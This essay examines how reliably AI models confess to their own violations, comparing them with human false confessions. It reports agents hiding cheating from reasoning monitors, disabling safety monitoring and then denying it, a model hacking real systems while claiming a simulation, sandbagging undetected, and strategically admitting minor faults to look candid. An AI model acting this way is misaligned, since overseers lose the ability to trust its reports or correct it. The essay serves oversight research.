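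Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any product. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

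The 61% fall in terminology exaggerates the decline in disclosure. If the model cheated 100 times at the beginning and, judging by the features of its solutions, 126 times at the end, it would have mentioned 89 cases at the beginning and 80 at the end, a decrease of only 10%. Much of the fall in terminology may therefore reflect shorter or vaguer mentions. However, the number of unmentioned cases would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the words in the reasoning would have seen an apparent decline in cheating while cheating was increasing.

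Google also examined a comparable run in which training could not penalize the model's reasoning. The model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Two runs are weak evidence, since Feng and colleagues found large differences even between runs that used the same procedure. But the change was in the direction one would expect from the penalty, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

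The accident also affects how researchers can build a record, since several of the studies described earlier used a model's reasoning to establish what it knew or intended. In Google's run, a record based on the reasoning would have missed about a ninth of the cheating at the beginning and more than a third at the end. If the model also left those acts out of its final reports, its measured omission rate would be too low.

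### One trained model at a time

To learn how a training procedure affects disclosure, researchers need to test more models trained with it, much as a criminologist interviews more offenders to learn about a group. Asking one model more questions gives them a more precise omission rate for that model, but they learn little about the next model the procedure will produce. Two models picked at random from Feng and colleagues' 20 runs would differ in disclosure rate by about 21 percentage points on average, assuming the rates follow a bell curve. Estimating the procedure's average rate to within 10 points would take roughly 15 complete training runs, no matter how many questions researchers asked each model.

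Few developers of large models could afford that. But they can check the model they intend to release, and check it again after any further training, even if its scores on other tests have not changed. Users who rely on published omission rates need to know which version the researchers tested, since an update under the same name may behave differently.

The same caution applies to methods that train models to confess. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their reviewer once, and Chaurasia and colleagues relied largely on a single random seed. Their results, and the F1 score of 0.98 for self-report fine-tuning, show that such training can produce a model whose confessions agree closely with a record, but not how often repeating the training would produce one.

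## False confessions

Training or a reworded question can make a model admit to more misbehavior, and some of the additional admissions may be false. Psychologists have studied false confessions mainly in police interrogations, where a false confession can lead to an innocent person's imprisonment.

### Why innocent people confess

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) divides false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized ones. Voluntary false confessions are made without pressure from the police, as when about 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son. Some people who confess this way want notoriety, but the most common motive may be to protect the real offender. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to the police, and about half of them said they had done so to protect someone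 else. These figures are self-reports, so they could be too high or too low.

In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to end the interrogation, to get some sleep or to avoid a harsher punishment. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after lengthy questioning. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and they were not exonerated for 13 years.

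In an internalized false confession, suspects come to believe that they may have committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. The police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed an infallible lie detector test. He began to doubt himself, then said "Well, it really looks like I did it", and later described a vivid false memory of cutting her throat. Xiao and colleagues' definition makes an internalized false confession honest but mistaken, whereas a compliant one is dishonest because it contradicts what the suspect judges to be true.

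In the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States, the interrogator accuses the suspect, rejects any denial and presents incriminating evidence, which may be invented. The interrogator then asks a question in which both options are admissions, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?"

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, more than 100 of which involved false confessions. The Innocence Project's *Research Resources* page estimates that about 25% of people exonerated by DNA had themselves confessed. Kassin and colleagues give nearly 30%, which includes cases where a codefendant's confession implicated the innocent person. The share is lower among exonerations of all kinds. False confessions occurred in 13% of the more than 3,600 cases in the National Registry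 of Exonerations, and MSUToday (2025) reports 15% for the registry's 2024 cases. A newer European registry lists 136 exonerations, 37% of which involved false confessions.

These figures show how often confessions occur among known wrongful convictions. They don't give the false-confession rate, which is the share of innocent suspects who confess when questioned, and nobody knows how many innocent suspects the police question. The registries also omit false confessors who were cleared before trial and those whose innocence nobody has established.

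### Details only the offender could know

Kassin and colleagues list four ways that later evidence can prove a confession false: it can show that no crime took place, that the suspect could not physically have committed it, that someone else did, or that forensic tests rule the suspect out. Without such evidence, police can check whether the confession contains true details that they have not made public. For example, a suspect who knows where the offender hid the weapon was probably involved.

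This test fails if the suspect learned the details from the police. Nearly all of the false confessions in the Wilson Center's database included details that, according to prosecutors, only the real offender could have known. An interrogator can give away such a detail in a leading question without noticing. Garrett (2015) recommends recording entire interrogations on video to show who mentioned each detail first.

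A confession can also discourage people from looking for other evidence. Garrett mentions a death penalty case from 1997 in which the authorities refused to run DNA tests because they already had a confession, which was false. Someone who reads a model's confession before its log could make a similar mistake.

### An interrogation of ChatGPT

In April 2026 The Intercept reported that Paul Heaton, a criminal justice researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, had used the Reid technique on ChatGPT. Heaton accused it of hacking his email and sending text messages to his contacts, which it could not do. ChatGPT denied this, even when Heaton told it things would go better if it confessed. Heaton then claimed that an OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a flaw in the code that made the hack possible. ChatGPT indicated that the accusation was impossible but that it could not disprove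 his claim. Heaton drafted a confession and revised the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it.

According to the final statement, OpenAI's investigation found that "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" had sent the texts because of a flaw. It continues, "I accept this conclusion", and offers to help prevent a recurrence. This counts as a false confession under a loose matching rule, but not under a strict one that requires the model to say it committed the act, because ChatGPT only accepts a finding that Heaton attributed to OpenAI. The statement doesn't mention the email account. Its details aren't evidence of guilt, since Heaton supplied the story.

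The case shows that a user can lead ChatGPT to endorse a false account of its conduct, but not how often this would happen. Heaton kept changing tactics until he succeeded. The invented evidence seems to have mattered most, but it came after the other pressure, and one conversation isn't enough to separate their effects. Heaton also didn't try the technique when ChatGPT had done what he accused it of, so the result doesn't show whether it produces more true confessions or more false ones.

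Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT does not suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep, and asked who could be safe if even ChatGPT confesses. But ChatGPT may be more vulnerable than people in other ways. It had no way to check what had happened inside OpenAI's systems, whereas a person wrongly accused of burglary can usually remember being somewhere else.

### Admitting to traits that nobody trained

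Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute measured how often models confess falsely by asking ordinary models about the hidden behaviors of model organisms. The ordinary models had not been trained to have these behaviors. Each one answered 40 questions about each of four traits, and the table shows how many times it claimed to have the trait.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
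|---|---|---|---|
| Making up citations on AI safety | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Giving Anthropic researchers only praise | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Promoting itself | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Llama's false-confession rate was 17.5 to 20%, depending on the trait, compared with 0 to 2.5% for the Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that simple self-report tests are often too error-prone for real audits.

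They counted every admission as false because the models had not been trained to have the traits, which is evidence about the models' training rather than their behavior. Language models sometimes make up citations, so an admission of doing so could be partly true. Llama admitted just as often to praising Anthropic researchers, and that admission is much less likely to be even partly true.

In another test, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions. Several questions, such as whether developers had trained it to assist users, were not accusations, so the rate for real accusations was higher. Llama answered "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective but "no" when asked if it had a secret one. A model organism that did have a hidden objective gave the same two answers. Without ordinary Llama's answers for comparison, the organism's "yes" would have looked like a successful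 confession.

Some false confessions contradict each other. When asked about deliberately doing badly on tests, Llama 3.1 8B said it had been trained to do so only on one programming benchmark, only on a type of security task, and only on one set of math problems. It also said it did so on every task. It falsely confessed on 6 of 11 such questions, and Llama 3.3 70B did on 3. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false confessions.

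These questions were about general tendencies, so the models had no transcript to consult. The rates may differ for questions about a task the model has just finished. False confessions also occur in that setting. The smaller of Casademunt and colleagues' censored models confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Confessions that fit the question

A model may also invent something to confess. Prasanna and colleagues trained student models to imitate model organisms, and trained a control student to imitate a model with no hidden tendency. They asked the control what it would admit in a simulation where honesty had no consequences. It replied that its goal was to replicate itself and accumulate data, even if this meant misleading users. It said it also wanted more computing resources and to become indispensable to its developer, a fictional company named in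 the prompt.

This confession was specific and sinister, but it had no basis in the model's training. When asked what made it different from other AI assistants, an ordinary Llama model described a milder goal, keeping users engaged. Prasanna and colleagues observe that the control's invented goals shared a general theme of engagement and data collection, but that the specifics depended largely on the question.

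The system prompt told both models that they had a distinctive goal and forbade them to deny it. A model without such a goal therefore had to disobey the prompt to answer truthfully. The Reid question of whether a killing was cold-blooded or an accident similarly gives an innocent suspect no truthful option.

The control's low false-confession rates for most of the 14 tendencies don't reflect this problem. The grader counted only confessions that matched a particular tendency, and self-replication was not one of the 14. The two tendencies with higher rates, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, resemble goals that Llama tends to invent. The ordinary Llama model already admitted to them in 6.5% and 9% of its answers, so the imitation training was not the only cause of the higher rates.

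Prasanna and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 answers at a time and either describe the model's hidden tendency or conclude that it had none. For the ordinary Llama model, the correct conclusion was always "none". Claude reached it in 8% of attempts when Llama's prompt forbade denials, 49% when the prompt claimed that Llama had a secret goal and asked for transparency, and 53% when the prompt gave Llama only a name and a developer. The claim about a secret goal therefore seems to have reduced Claude's accuracy less than the ban on denials and the demand to name the goal in every answer.

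Even with the most neutral prompt, Claude wrongly found a hidden tendency in nearly half of its attempts. This may be partly because its instructions were to commit to the most likely behavior even if the evidence was weak.

### Long confessions

Gabriel Wu of OpenAI pointed out that the length of confessions may also cause false positives. The judge that scored confessions during OpenAI's training tended to give longer ones higher scores, so the model may have learned to write more. A longer confession contains more sentences that a grader could mistake for an admission of the act in question. If each item in a confession has an independent 1% chance of being misread this way, a confession with 5 items will produce a false positive about 5% of the time, and one with 20 items about 18% of the time.

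This would help explain the slight rise in false admissions that OpenAI saw on some tests. To reduce the problem, researchers can limit the number of items in a confession and require the grader to quote the sentence that admits the act. They should also check whether the false-confession rate rises with the length of confessions.

### Checks for suggestibility

A study needs enough clean runs, meaning runs without a violation, to measure how often the model confesses falsely. If the model makes no false confessions in *n* independent clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The result of 0 out of 40 for Qwen 3.5 is compatible with a rate of about 7%, and showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Some of these runs should look suspicious, because an agent that opened the test file and left it unchanged may be easier to persuade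 that it cheated than one that never opened it.

Researchers should also ask about violations that did not happen, including in runs where the model did something else wrong. Cooney and colleagues asked the model organisms that secretly assume a user's gender whether they also knew the user's age or hair color. Similarly, researchers could ask an agent that rigged a test whether it also deleted a backup folder, when it had not. If it admits to both, its admission about the test may be mere agreement. The invented violation should be about as serious and plausible as the real one, and the log must be able to rule it out, since a true confession can look false when the record is incomplete. Accepting incompatible accusations, as Llama 3.1 8B did, can reveal suggestibility without any log.

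The main question should be neutral and allow the model to answer "yes", "no" or "I can't tell". To measure the effect of pressure, a researcher can copy each saved run several times and change only the questioning. The researcher asks the neutral question in one copy, adds a false claim that a monitor has flagged the run in another, and repeats the question after each denial in a third. Comparing the answers in clean runs would show how much each kind of pressure raises the false-confession rate, which Heaton's single conversation could not show.

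According to The Intercept, police questioned more than half of the exonerees in false-confession cases for over 12 hours. A researcher can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, and even a rare false confession will probably turn up eventually. The researcher should therefore set the number of repetitions in advance and report every attempt.

To check the details of a confession, the researcher should start with an open question that reveals nothing about the suspected violation. A scorer can then compare each detail in the answer with the log and give no credit for anything the question already contained. A later question can include a deliberate mistake, such as the name of a file the agent never edited. A model that corrects the mistake is using its own information, while one that accepts it may be deferring to the questioner.

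### When the model can reread its transcript

The police usually know that a crime took place and need to find out who did it, whereas a person overseeing an AI agent usually knows which agent did the work and needs to find out whether it broke a rule. Details in the agent's confession help because the overseer can check them against the log, but they do not show that the agent knows something only the offender could know. An agent that accurately describes the special case in the temperature converter may have reread its program, as any other model could.

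A model can even confess to something it did not write. When Chaurasia and colleagues inserted wrong answers, one of their trained models often confessed to writing them. Its admissions described the text accurately but were wrong about who wrote it.

Withholding the transcript doesn't solve the problem, because a model normally has no other memory of the run. It can only guess from the task description and whatever it knows about its own tendencies. The question then tests how well the model predicts behavior, which models have done poorly, instead of its honesty about a particular act. A correct guess may only mean that cheating is common on such tasks. An honest model should answer that it cannot tell, so a confident confession is a sign of suggestibility even if it is true.

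Withholding the transcript makes more sense when the question is about a tendency trained into the model. One of Prasanna and colleagues' model organisms becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Its student learned from single replies, which cannot show enthusiasm growing over a conversation, yet it described this tendency in more than 80% of its answers. A few training examples attributed similar behavior to other characters, but removing them did not lower the confession rate. The control student, given the same questions and prompt, described the tendency in at most 1.5% of its answers, so the questions alone do not explain where the detail came from.

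## What a confession, or its absence, tells an overseer

An overseer has only a model's answer and wants to know what the model did. Omission and false-confession rates give the probability of each answer given what the model did, so the overseer can use Bayes' rule to find the probability of a violation given the answer. This also requires the share of runs that contain a violation.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, confesses to 80% of those violations, and confesses falsely after 2% of its clean runs. In 10,000 runs it commits 100 violations and confesses to 80. It also makes 198 false confessions in the other 9,900 runs. Of its 278 confessions, 80 are true, so a confession raises the probability of a violation from 1% to about 29%. Of the 9,722 runs without a confession, 20 contain a violation, so silence lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

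In general, let π be the share of runs with a violation, *s* the share of violations confessed, and *f* the false-confession rate. The probability of a violation is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*) after a confession, and

π(1 − *s*) / (π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)) after none.

The table keeps *f* at 2% and changes the other two numbers.

| Probability of a violation beforehand | Violations confessed | After a confession | After no confession |
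|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 30% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 63% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 94% | 42% |

The 30% rows matter if models confess less readily to serious violations. In those rows, when 1% of runs contain a violation, a run without a confession still has a 0.7% chance of containing one, hardly lower than the 1% before the overseer asked. That chance is low almost entirely because violations are rare.

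Halving the false-confession rate to 1% raises the probability of misbehavior after a confession from 29% to 45%, but barely changes the probability after silence. Halving the omission rate to 10% halves the probability after silence, but raises the probability after a confession only to 31%.

A denial carries the least weight when other evidence already points to a violation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks and that one of them denied it. If a log makes a violation 90% likely, a denial lowers that probability to 65% for a model that confesses to 80% of its violations, and to 87% for one that confesses to 30%. The overseer should still investigate in both cases.

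Asking a model to confess again helps less than it seems to, because the same model reads the same transcript each time. One commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues suggested requesting a second confession covering whatever the first left out, then a third, and so on. If each confession independently omitted 20% of violations, only 0.8% would be missing from all three, though false confessions would rise from 2% to about 6%. But if the model misunderstood the rule in 15 of its 100 violations, it will probably omit those 15 however often the overseer asks.

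### How many known violations a test needs

The results in the table depend on an omission rate that researchers have to measure. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that a model omits fewer than 5% of its violations. If the true omission rate were 5%, the model would confess to all of *n* independent violations with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the researchers need 59 known violations and a confession to every one. If the model omits one, they need 93 violations in total. Showing with the same confidence that the omission rate is below 1% takes 299 violations with no omissions.

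Serious real violations are too rare to measure how often models leave them out of their self-reports. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found four such incidents, covering seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. Even if the models had freely admitted everything in all four, the result would be compatible with an omission rate as high as 53%.

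Planted cases therefore have to stand in for real ones. Developers already build them to test other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the tests of the company's monitoring system. Researchers could ask the model about misbehavior at the end of the same runs.

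Anthropic also rebuilt the worst of its incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At those rates, a researcher could collect 59 violations in about 75 runs of Mythos 5 or 200 runs of a newer model, but the omission rate would apply only to that one scenario. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might answer differently when asked about an attack they believed to be real.

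The way researchers plant a behavior can greatly change the result. The three lie detectors that scored 0.65 or less on the model organisms built by Cooney and colleagues scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that the researchers had only instructed to lie. A researcher who tested only instructed lies would have greatly overestimated the detectors. Confession rates measured on only one kind of planted case could be misleading in the same way.

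For the most serious violations, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a developer's control, researchers may have no examples from the model's own behavior. They might then have to write the violation into a transcript and ask the model about it. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post doubted that a model would mistake a real attack of this kind for part of its training, even after practice on such transcripts. The transcript test also measures whether the model reports an act it did not choose, which may be easier to admit.

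### Why counting confessions misranks models

A company might compare two agents by counting how often each confesses, without checking the records. Suppose both agents break a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs and neither ever confesses falsely. If Agent A admits 90 of its violations and Agent B admits 50, A looks almost twice as badly behaved, although the only difference is that it is more honest.

With known error rates, the company can correct the counts. If λ is the share of runs with a confession, the share with a violation is

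π = (λ − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With a false-confession rate of 2%, A confesses in 10.8% of runs and B in 6.8%, and the formula gives a violation rate of 10% for both. But the company has to know *s* for each agent separately. If it measured 90% for A and assumed the same for B, it would estimate that B breaks the rule in only 5.5% of runs. Criminologists faced this problem, called differential validity, when they compared groups of young offenders. It can reverse a ranking as well as exaggerate a difference. An agent that admits 90% of its 60 violations makes 54 confessions, while B makes only 50 from 100 violations.

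Ranking agents by how often they confess to misbehavior would give developers a bad incentive. The easiest way to improve an agent's position would be to make it confess less, which a developer could do by accident when training it for something else.

### Violations that nobody caught

A larger sample makes the measured omission rate more precise but doesn't remove selection bias, because researchers can only ask about violations that someone caught or planted. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, monitors catch 80, and the agent omits 8 of those when asked. The measured omission rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from 8% to 28%, depending on what the agent would say about the other 20. With ten times as many runs, the range would be the same. In practice the range is wider, because the number of violations the monitors missed (the dark figure) is unknown and has to be estimated.

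There is reason to expect uncaught violations to differ from caught ones. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company found a fourth weeks later, after realizing that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, an omission unrelated to honesty. A more worrying failure appeared when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as doing no real harm. A model that reasons this way may also answer "no" when asked whether it did anything harmful. Monitors would then miss largely the same violations that the model leaves out of its confessions.

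Researchers can find some uncaught violations through other channels. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to detect misbehavior from the way users respond to it, although this works only if users notice the misbehavior. Planted violations allow a more direct check because the researcher knows where all of them are. The researcher can run the usual monitors over the transcripts and compare the omission rate for violations the monitors caught with the rate for those they missed. If the rate were much higher for missed violations, an estimate based only on caught ones would be too low.

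### Reporting what a reviewer would conclude

A model could also learn to give the answer a human reviewer would give, instead of reporting what it knows. Readers raised this objection to the argument for confession training in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It goes back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described about four years earlier. In their standard example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the people conclude that the diamond is safe. An AI that has learned to give answers people accept will also say the diamond is safe, even if it has information showing otherwise.

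In most training examples, the truthful answer is also the one a human reviewer would give, so training rewards truthfulness and imitation equally. When the reviewer is wrong, the two answers differ, and the one that imitates the reviewer gets the higher reward. One commenter on Barak and colleagues' post stressed that this is a bias, not random noise. Models can learn well from feedback with random errors, because those tend to cancel out, but they also learn any consistent error.

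Another commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing by itself and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The judge then accepts a confession that mentions only trivial faults 99.9% of the time, and one that reveals the tampering 95% of the time. OpenAI's argument requires the judge to accept true confessions more often than false denials, but in this example it accepts true confessions less often.

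The commenter suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault accurately confessed. If an accepted confession normally earns 1 point, a bonus of just over 0.05 would make honesty score higher in this example. For tampering so subtle that the judge accepts only one accurate explanation in five, the bonus would have to be about 4. But a model could then also gain by confessing to serious violations it hadn't committed, if the judge accepted more than a fifth of those confessions.

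Barak and colleagues replied that a model would have to predict almost perfectly what it can get away with. If the model is unsure, admitting the act is safer, because it can point to evidence the judge will accept. They were also exploring a judge with more computing time than the model it judges, and a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering or judgment call out of a confession. These measures make a false denial riskier, but the penalty works only when the judge discovers the omission.

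Other readers defended the method for different reasons. One proposed training tasks with subtle, planted chances to cheat, so that the judge would know the right answer in advance. The critic agreed that this might work for models of roughly human ability, but thought a capable model concealing its aims could recognize such tasks and be honest only there. Another reader argued that an imitator has to guess how people will evaluate each case, and will guess wrong if the evaluation varies enough. A third pointed out that Christiano's problem requires a solution that works in the worst case, but a method can be useful without meeting that standard. The critic also expected confessions to help with blatant cheating by present models. The disagreement is mainly about how long confessions will keep helping as models get better at predicting their judges.

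A record check can test for imitation if it includes runs that mislead reviewers. The researcher shows people the same transcripts that the model can see and asks them whether the agent broke a rule. The useful runs are the violations that reviewers miss and the clean runs that they wrongly condemn. A model that reports the truth will confess to the missed violations and deny wrongdoing in the clean runs, while an imitator will do the reverse. A model that doesn't confess to a subtle violation may be imitating reviewers, or it may have overlooked the violation too. A correct confession that the reviewers could not have made is good evidence against imitation, at least for violations of that kind.

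### Goals a model is unaware of, and small faults it admits

Even an honest model cannot confess to misbehavior it doesn't know about. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it. They conclude that developers must also look for such goals directly. Such a model would sincerely deny having the goal, and collecting more denials would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

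The Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it can be to tell lack of awareness from concealment. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that had installed the package to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first reported that it had believed this. Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, each shown a single piece of the evidence, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

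Anthropic also questioned the model about the incident. The model answered inconsistently and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The list experiment in *Strangers to Themselves*, which hid individual answers in a count, produced nothing useful. However, those models were predicting their behavior, not answering questions about a recorded act. An admission that depends on the audience suggests concealment but does not prove it, because the promise of privacy may have encouraged the model to agree. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

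A model that conceals strategically can admit something minor, as in the tampering example, and appear candid. Suppose 1% of runs contain a serious violation, and the model admits it in 30% of those runs, admits only a minor fault in 60%, and admits nothing in 10%. In the other runs, it admits only a minor fault 28% of the time and admits nothing 70% of the time. The probability of a serious violation is then 2.1% after a minor admission, but 0.14% after none. An overseer who took a minor admission as a sign of openness would check less carefully when a serious violation was more likely. Other rates could reverse this result, so researchers have to measure minor and serious admissions separately.

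Barak and colleagues hope to make honesty in confessions a reflex, much as developers could train a model to always write an exclamation mark after the word "apple". Even a very capable model might then be unable to lie when asked for a confession. They expect that a model intent on hiding something could still try to get around the reflex by writing material into its own context to make its later confession misleading. They do not yet know how to prevent this, but would consider it progress if models had to resort to it.

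### Two standards of evidence

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors, and the distinction applies equally to confessions. The weak hope is that the method is one useful tool among several for finding misbehavior. It can help even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that the method supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. A developer could then base a safety argument on the result.

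One reason to favor the weak hope is that harm comes from what models do, whatever they believe. But the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without being caught, and detecting that awareness would reveal more than observing a few actions. A single harmful act may be a mistake that the model will not repeat, while evidence that it also has a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

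Confessions can already meet the weak standard. In the example with 10,000 runs, a reviewer who reads only the 278 runs with a confession finds 80 of the 100 violations. Reading 278 runs at random would turn up about three. False confessions take some time to check, but they do little other harm if the reviewer checks each run before acting. Even a model that confesses to 30% of its violations would save a reviewer much work. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post suggested that confessions could also reveal faults in training tasks. If a model admits that it exploited a broken test, the developer can repair the test and remove a reason to cheat.

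The strong standard is much harder to meet. The opening example doesn't show that it is met, because the probability that the run was clean was already 99% before anyone asked, and silence raised it only to 99.8%. A fairer test starts from real uncertainty. If a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or not have a hidden goal, and models without one falsely confess 2% of the time, a denial lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 5% only if models that have one confess about 95% of the time.

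Demonstrating that rate again requires many cases, and each case is now an entire model with a known hidden goal. The developer would need 59 such models, all of which confess. Cooney and colleagues had 13. Their best detector had an accuracy of 0.82. If it erred equally often in both directions, a verdict of "honest" would lower the probability that a model is lying from 50% only to 18%. They describe the strong hope as well out of reach of current methods and the weak hope as plausible. No published results on confessions support a higher rating, because researchers have mostly tested confessions on blatant faults, on planted goals, or where the model had no clear reason to lie.

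### Confessions and written reasoning

An overseer can read a model's written reasoning instead of asking it what it did. Barak and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving a monitor the model's reasoning, its confession, or both. They scored the monitor by g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases it detects by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor with the error rates from the opening example would score 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.78, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

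Reasoning was often the better source, but confessions improved the monitor's score in some tests. Barak and colleagues regard the comparison as preliminary and expect a comparison on cheating to be more informative. For now, OpenAI's results support reading the reasoning where it is available and using confessions as a supplement.

That advantage may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it hard for them to hide anything in it. By September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

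OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change to better basic training and some design changes, which let models solve more problems without writing anything down, and to reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text, which can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, though it measured only these two indirect signs. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

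Confessions still work without written reasoning, so they could become more valuable as reasoning becomes less informative. One reader of Barak and colleagues' post saw no reason to expect this, arguing that a model aware enough to keep incriminating hints out of its reasoning would be just as careful in a confession. The reply was that such a model may be unable to avoid being honest in either. The answer affects how much an overseer gains from using both sources, but no published experiment has settled it. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning misses 30 of 100 violations and the model omits 20 from its confessions. About 6 go undetected if the errors are independent, but all 20 do if the model omits only violations that the monitor also misses. Testing the two methods separately can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should test both on the same violations and count how many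 both miss.

### What a published confession rate should state

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives a "false negative" probability of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model omits 4.4% of its violations. OpenAI defines it as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then fails to confess, so runs without a violation count in the denominator. For a single test with that result, the omission rate would depend on how often the model misbehaved:

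| Runs with a violation | Violation and no confession | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 25% | 4.4% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 5% |

OpenAI's chart sorts the outcomes of each test into the four combinations of violation and confession. Any published rate should come with those four counts, so that readers can calculate the omission rate, the false-confession rate and the margin of error, and can redo the Bayesian calculation for settings where violations are more or less common. For example, a good report might state that a model committed 100 violations in 1,000 runs and admitted 80 of them, a confession rate of 80% with a 95% interval of roughly 71 to 87%, and that it confessed falsely after 18 of the 900 clean runs.

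The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how they were produced. The report should give the exact model version, the number of separately trained models tested, the exact question, and what was in the model's context when it answered. It should also state whether "unsure", a refusal or a partial admission counted as a confession. It should name the behavioral record used to check the answers, estimate how many violations that record misses, and say whether the violations were natural, provoked or written into the transcript. Serious violations should have a separate row, even if there are only a few, because a good average over hundreds of trivial ones can hide them.

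Accurate confessions alone don't show that the model has special knowledge of itself. Most of the positive correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* failed at least one of the study's controls, such as the question about AI agents in general. A similar control for confessions is to have a different model read the same transcript and answer the same question. If that model is equally accurate, the overseer can still use the confessions, but could get the same information from the second model, which has no reason to protect the agent.

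Real incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but developers can publish them individually. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026, began with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the preceding six months. Developers could ask the model about each incident before showing it the findings, then publish its answer next to the log, whether it admitted or denied the act.
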